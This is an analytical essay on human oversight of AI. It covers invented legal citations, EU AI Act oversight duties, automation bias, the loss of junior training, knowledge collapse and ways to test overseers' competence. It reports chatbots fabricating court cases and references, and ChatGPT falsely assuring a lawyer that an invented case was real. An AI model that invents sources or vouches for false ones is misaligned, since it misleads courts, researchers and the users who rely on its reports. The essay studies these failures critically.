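Checking whether a court case exists takes no legal knowledge. Anyone can search for its name in a database, and if nothing comes up, the case was probably invented. Invented cases still reach judges, so it is not enough for a check to be easy.

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had practised for about 30 years. He had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a list of court decisions around the world that deal with material invented by AI. The list had passed 500 decisions by November 2025 and was growing by two or three a day.

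Charlotin's list can't show how common the problem is, since it includes only cases that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its answers. Many of the people on it were representing themselves, but lawyers, who know how to look up a case, also appear regularly. In one claim before the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and his solicitor hadn't checked it.

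Scientists have the same problem. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. Experts in publishing have this problem too. The editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published their own editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were false or seriously wrong. Looking up all 31 would have taken about half an hour, at a minute each.

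These people could have found the errors but didn't look, like the students who accepted a rigged calculator's subtraction. Automatic checks could fix that, though merely easier ones won't. A court's filing system or a journal's website could search for every citation and reject any it can't find, so the check wouldn't depend on anyone remembering or bothering to do it.

Such a search would confirm only that a source exists. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that draw on real databases and found that they gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, for between 17% and 33% of questions. Newer tools may do better, but these errors are harder for a layperson to catch. For example, a chatbot might quote a sentence from a real judgment, and the user might find that exact sentence there. But if it comes from the opinion of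 a judge who disagreed with the majority, it isn't the law, and the user has to know enough about courts to check whose opinion it is.

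## The legal duty to oversee AI, and who will be competent to do it

Some laws require people to oversee AI, on the assumption that competent people will be available. The best-known is the European Union's AI Act, which applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants or help decide who gets welfare benefits, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. These duties don't apply to a lawyer who drafts a brief with an ordinary chatbot.

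According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that build a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of their own automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, overrule or reverse the output
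- stop the system safely

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU fast-tracked the change to beat the August deadline, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties of organisations that use AI now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring, welfare and similar uses, and on 2 August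 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support their staff in learning about it, and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU made this change because it considered the old duty a burden, particularly for small companies.

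### Competent at what?

The Act doesn't define competence. Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank 400 applicants for nursing posts, and the system ranks an excellent nurse 380th because it doesn't recognise her foreign diploma. The recruiter who oversees the system may understand the software and automation bias, but to catch this mistake she would have to look far down the list and know what the diploma is worth. The Act's preamble mentions AI literacy as an important part of an overseer's competence, but it wouldn't help the recruiter here.

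The Act also doesn't specify how employers should test overseers' competence, how often they should retest it, or how many errors an overseer should catch. A recruiter who was competent in 2027 could have lost the skill by 2032 without her employer noticing. Fines can reach €15 million or more, but without a definition of competence, it is hard to prove that someone lacks it. Other laws fill part of the gap. Doctors, for example, need a medical licence whether or not they use AI. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but they are late, which is one of the EU's reasons for the delay.

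*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether awareness of automation bias is enough. The Act makes the system's builder responsible for enabling this awareness, but the bias also depends on the workplace. A recruiter who must review 400 applications by noon will probably accept the AI's ranking, however well the builder has warned her. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were still less accurate when some of the AI's advice was wrong.

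The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm each match made by a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Police and border authorities can be exempt if the law considers the requirement disproportionate. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. But a false match usually involves two people who look alike, and both checkers will see the resemblance, so the true figure is probably closer to 30% than to 9%.

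### Rules that make bad systems look safe

Requiring people to oversee AI may be worse than having no rule if they can't do it. Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. In London, for example, police officers judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

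Green's larger complaint is that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official when something goes wrong. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition misidentified him, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". The officers could have investigated better, but they hadn't chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

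Before agencies use an algorithm, Green would require them to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then obtain public approval. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people think they needn't worry about AI if a human looks over it.

Defenders of the AI Act can point out that it sets requirements for accuracy and data quality as well as oversight, and that Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain. The requirement that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively could even be read as a ban on any that nobody can oversee effectively. On that reading, the Act already contains part of what Green wants, but the ban will have little effect unless regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch errors.

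Oversight may still work in some places, even on Green's evidence. He mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled many of their algorithm's errors, and he thinks better design could help. Much of his other evidence concerns scores that predict, for example, whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't tell by looking at a defendant whether the score is right, and may never find out. The nurse's diploma is different, because someone who knows about foreign qualifications can see the mistake. Green's criticism is therefore strongest where even an expert has little to check the answer against. Elsewhere, oversight could work, but only with enough experts.

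### Why firms may stop training experts

Article 26 increases the demand for competent people, but it doesn't require anyone to train them. Many professions have trained their experts by giving beginners routine work, such as reviewing contracts in law or checking invoices in accounting. If AI can do this work for less, a firm can save money by hiring fewer juniors and later recruit experienced people from firms that still train them.

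In an example with invented numbers, ten firms each decide whether to train one junior. Training her costs £120,000 more over the training period than letting AI do her work. Over the rest of her career, the mistakes she catches would have cost £200,000 more than her pay. She has a 40% chance of staying with the firm that trained her, and is otherwise equally likely to join any of the other nine.

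| Choice | Average gain per firm |
|---|---|
| All ten firms train | £80,000 |
| Nine train and one doesn't: each firm that trains | £67,000 |
| Nine train and one doesn't: the firm that doesn't | £120,000 |
| No firm trains | £0 |

A firm that trains a junior spends £120,000 and can expect only 40% of £200,000, or £80,000, in return. It therefore loses £40,000 by training, whatever the other firms do. But if they all reason like this, nobody trains, and each firm misses out on the £80,000 it would have gained if they had all trained.

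The shortage would also take a long time to appear. If the firms have 300 experts between them, with careers of 30 years, about 10 retire each year, so about 250 would remain five years after training stops. Once anyone noticed a shortage, training replacements would take years.

Before AI, firms trained people even though competitors could poach them afterwards. One explanation, which the economist Gary Becker gave in the 1960s, is that trainees pay for skills they can use anywhere by accepting low wages at first. In the example, the firm would no longer have a reason not to train the junior if she accepted £40,000 less over her training. She might do so if she expected a much higher salary later, but not if she couldn't pay her rent in the meantime. As AI gets cheaper and better at junior work, the pay cut she would need to accept grows.

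The example also assumes that firms will still need experts. If AI became so reliable that a human checker caught mistakes worth only £50,000, it would make sense for every firm to stop training them. The problem arises when experts remain valuable but no single firm has enough reason to train them.

### Knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model a similar problem for a whole community. They assume that good decisions require both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), from MIT's Stone Center, gives the example of investing. An investor needs to know how shares differ from government bonds, but also how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money.

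People who study their own situation also learn something general, and a little of this adds to the shared stock. They don't take that benefit to others into account when they decide how hard to study. AI then changes their decisions in three steps:

1. AI gives people good advice about their own situations, so they put less effort into learning.
2. The shared stock shrinks because people add less to it.
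3. General knowledge makes it more worthwhile to learn about one's own situation. When there is less of it, people make even less effort.

If the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though it gives each of them better advice today.

The result depends heavily on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured this. It also criticises the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That criticism looks stronger after OpenAI's October mathematics results, if most of them are correct.

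*Your LLM needs a grandmother*, by Robbins, objects that the model by Acemoglu and colleagues has no overlapping generations. In reality, older people who learned before AI can pass on what they know. This should slow a collapse, but it won't prevent one if younger people don't bother to learn from them. The model was published as a working paper without peer review, and it addresses how much people learn rather than whether they can catch an AI's mistakes.

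As the Stone Center describes it, their drastic remedy is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to let shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on how accurate AI may be. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible. It would also be hard to explain to a patient why her doctor's AI has to be less accurate than it could be. A more attractive result of the model is that better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

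### Checking that costs too much

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. It assumes that the cost of automation falls quickly as computing improves, while limits on human time and experience keep the cost of verification from falling as fast. Under these assumptions, more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms then have an incentive to use AI without checking its work, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk.

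In this model, people build expertise through routine work, so automating that work reduces the number of future checkers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn what they know into training data for the AI that will replace them. They warn that an AI used to check another AI may share its blind spots.

The widening gap follows almost directly from the assumptions about costs. But verification becomes cheaper too where Lean can check a proof or every citation can be looked up on a court's website. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues want more investment in verification tools. They also recommend "synthetic practice", in which AI helps people build skill faster than routine work would, and liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their AI causes.

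Liability would make experts more valuable to the firms that employ them, but it wouldn't stop poaching. In the example of the ten firms, a firm with a 40% chance of keeping an expert would train her only if she would catch mistakes worth more than £300,000. Society would benefit from her training if those mistakes were worth more than £120,000.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers, so the gap is mainly among people at the start of their careers, as one would expect if AI were replacing junior work.

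Other economists attribute more of the gap to remote work. Many jobs that AI can help with, such as programming, are also jobs people can do from home, and beginners are hard to train from a distance. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers received more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that this mattered most for junior engineers. If remote work is the main cause, the profession still loses future experts, but restricting AI wouldn't prevent that loss.

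The number of young employees is also only a rough measure of how many experts a profession will have later, because it doesn't show how much those employees are learning. A profession with 19% fewer beginners might still produce enough experts if it trains them well, while one that hires as many as ever could run short if its juniors spend their days approving AI drafts. Employment figures would still include the programmers who learned less about Trio when they had a chatbot.

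### Paying for practice and testing it

AI companies have little commercial reason to solve this problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling, though they searched only titles and abstracts, and much of the research on deskilling appears in medical or education journals. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) adds that developers train models largely on people's immediate ratings of answers. A user may rate a complete solution highly because it saves her an hour, even if she would have learned more by doing the work.

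A levy could give firms a reason to train juniors. If each of the ten firms paid £50,000 into a fund, and each firm that trained a junior got £50,000 back, a firm would be £10,000 better off training than not training. But firms may not spend the money on beginners. After the United Kingdom introduced an apprenticeship levy in 2017, the number of new apprentices in England fell by about a quarter within a year, and employers used more of the money for older staff and more advanced courses.

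People who are already trained could work without AI at scheduled times. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In Casner and colleagues' simulator study, however, pilots had more trouble with navigation and with recognising failed instruments than with hand-flying, so hand-flying may be the wrong thing to practise. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose AI suggests diagnoses should sometimes work out the diagnosis herself before she sees the suggestion. Nobody knows how often is enough. The Polish endoscopists did almost half their examinations without AI and their detection rate still fell, though lost skill may not have been the reason.

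Regular tests could show whether the practice is working. Airline pilots in Europe normally have to pass a simulator check every six months. The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In 2014 John Hayes and colleagues compared American doctors who had to renew their certificates every ten years with others certified for life, about a hundred in all. They found no significant differences on ten measures of the quality of care. But these measures covered routine care, such as controlling blood pressure, and a doctor could do well on them without being good at catching rare errors.

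An ordinary exam may also test the wrong skill. A doctor who is asked how often a patient with arthritis should take methotrexate already knows what to think about, and she could find the answer in a reference book. A better test would be to give her a plan with twelve medicines, one of them wrong, and see whether she notices.

Airports do something similar during normal work. Some X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, then show the screener whether she caught it. This gives her feedback and keeps her from getting used to seeing only harmless bags. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a type of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone who oversees an AI that is right 99% of the time has the same difficulty.

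A hospital could plant wrong doses in AI-written plans and record how many each nurse caught and how often each nurse rejected a correct dose. These records would give regulators the evidence of competence that Article 26 doesn't specify, and show the hospital which nurses needed more practice. The planted errors would take up some of the nurses' time, and the hospital would need an automatic block to keep the wrong doses from reaching patients.
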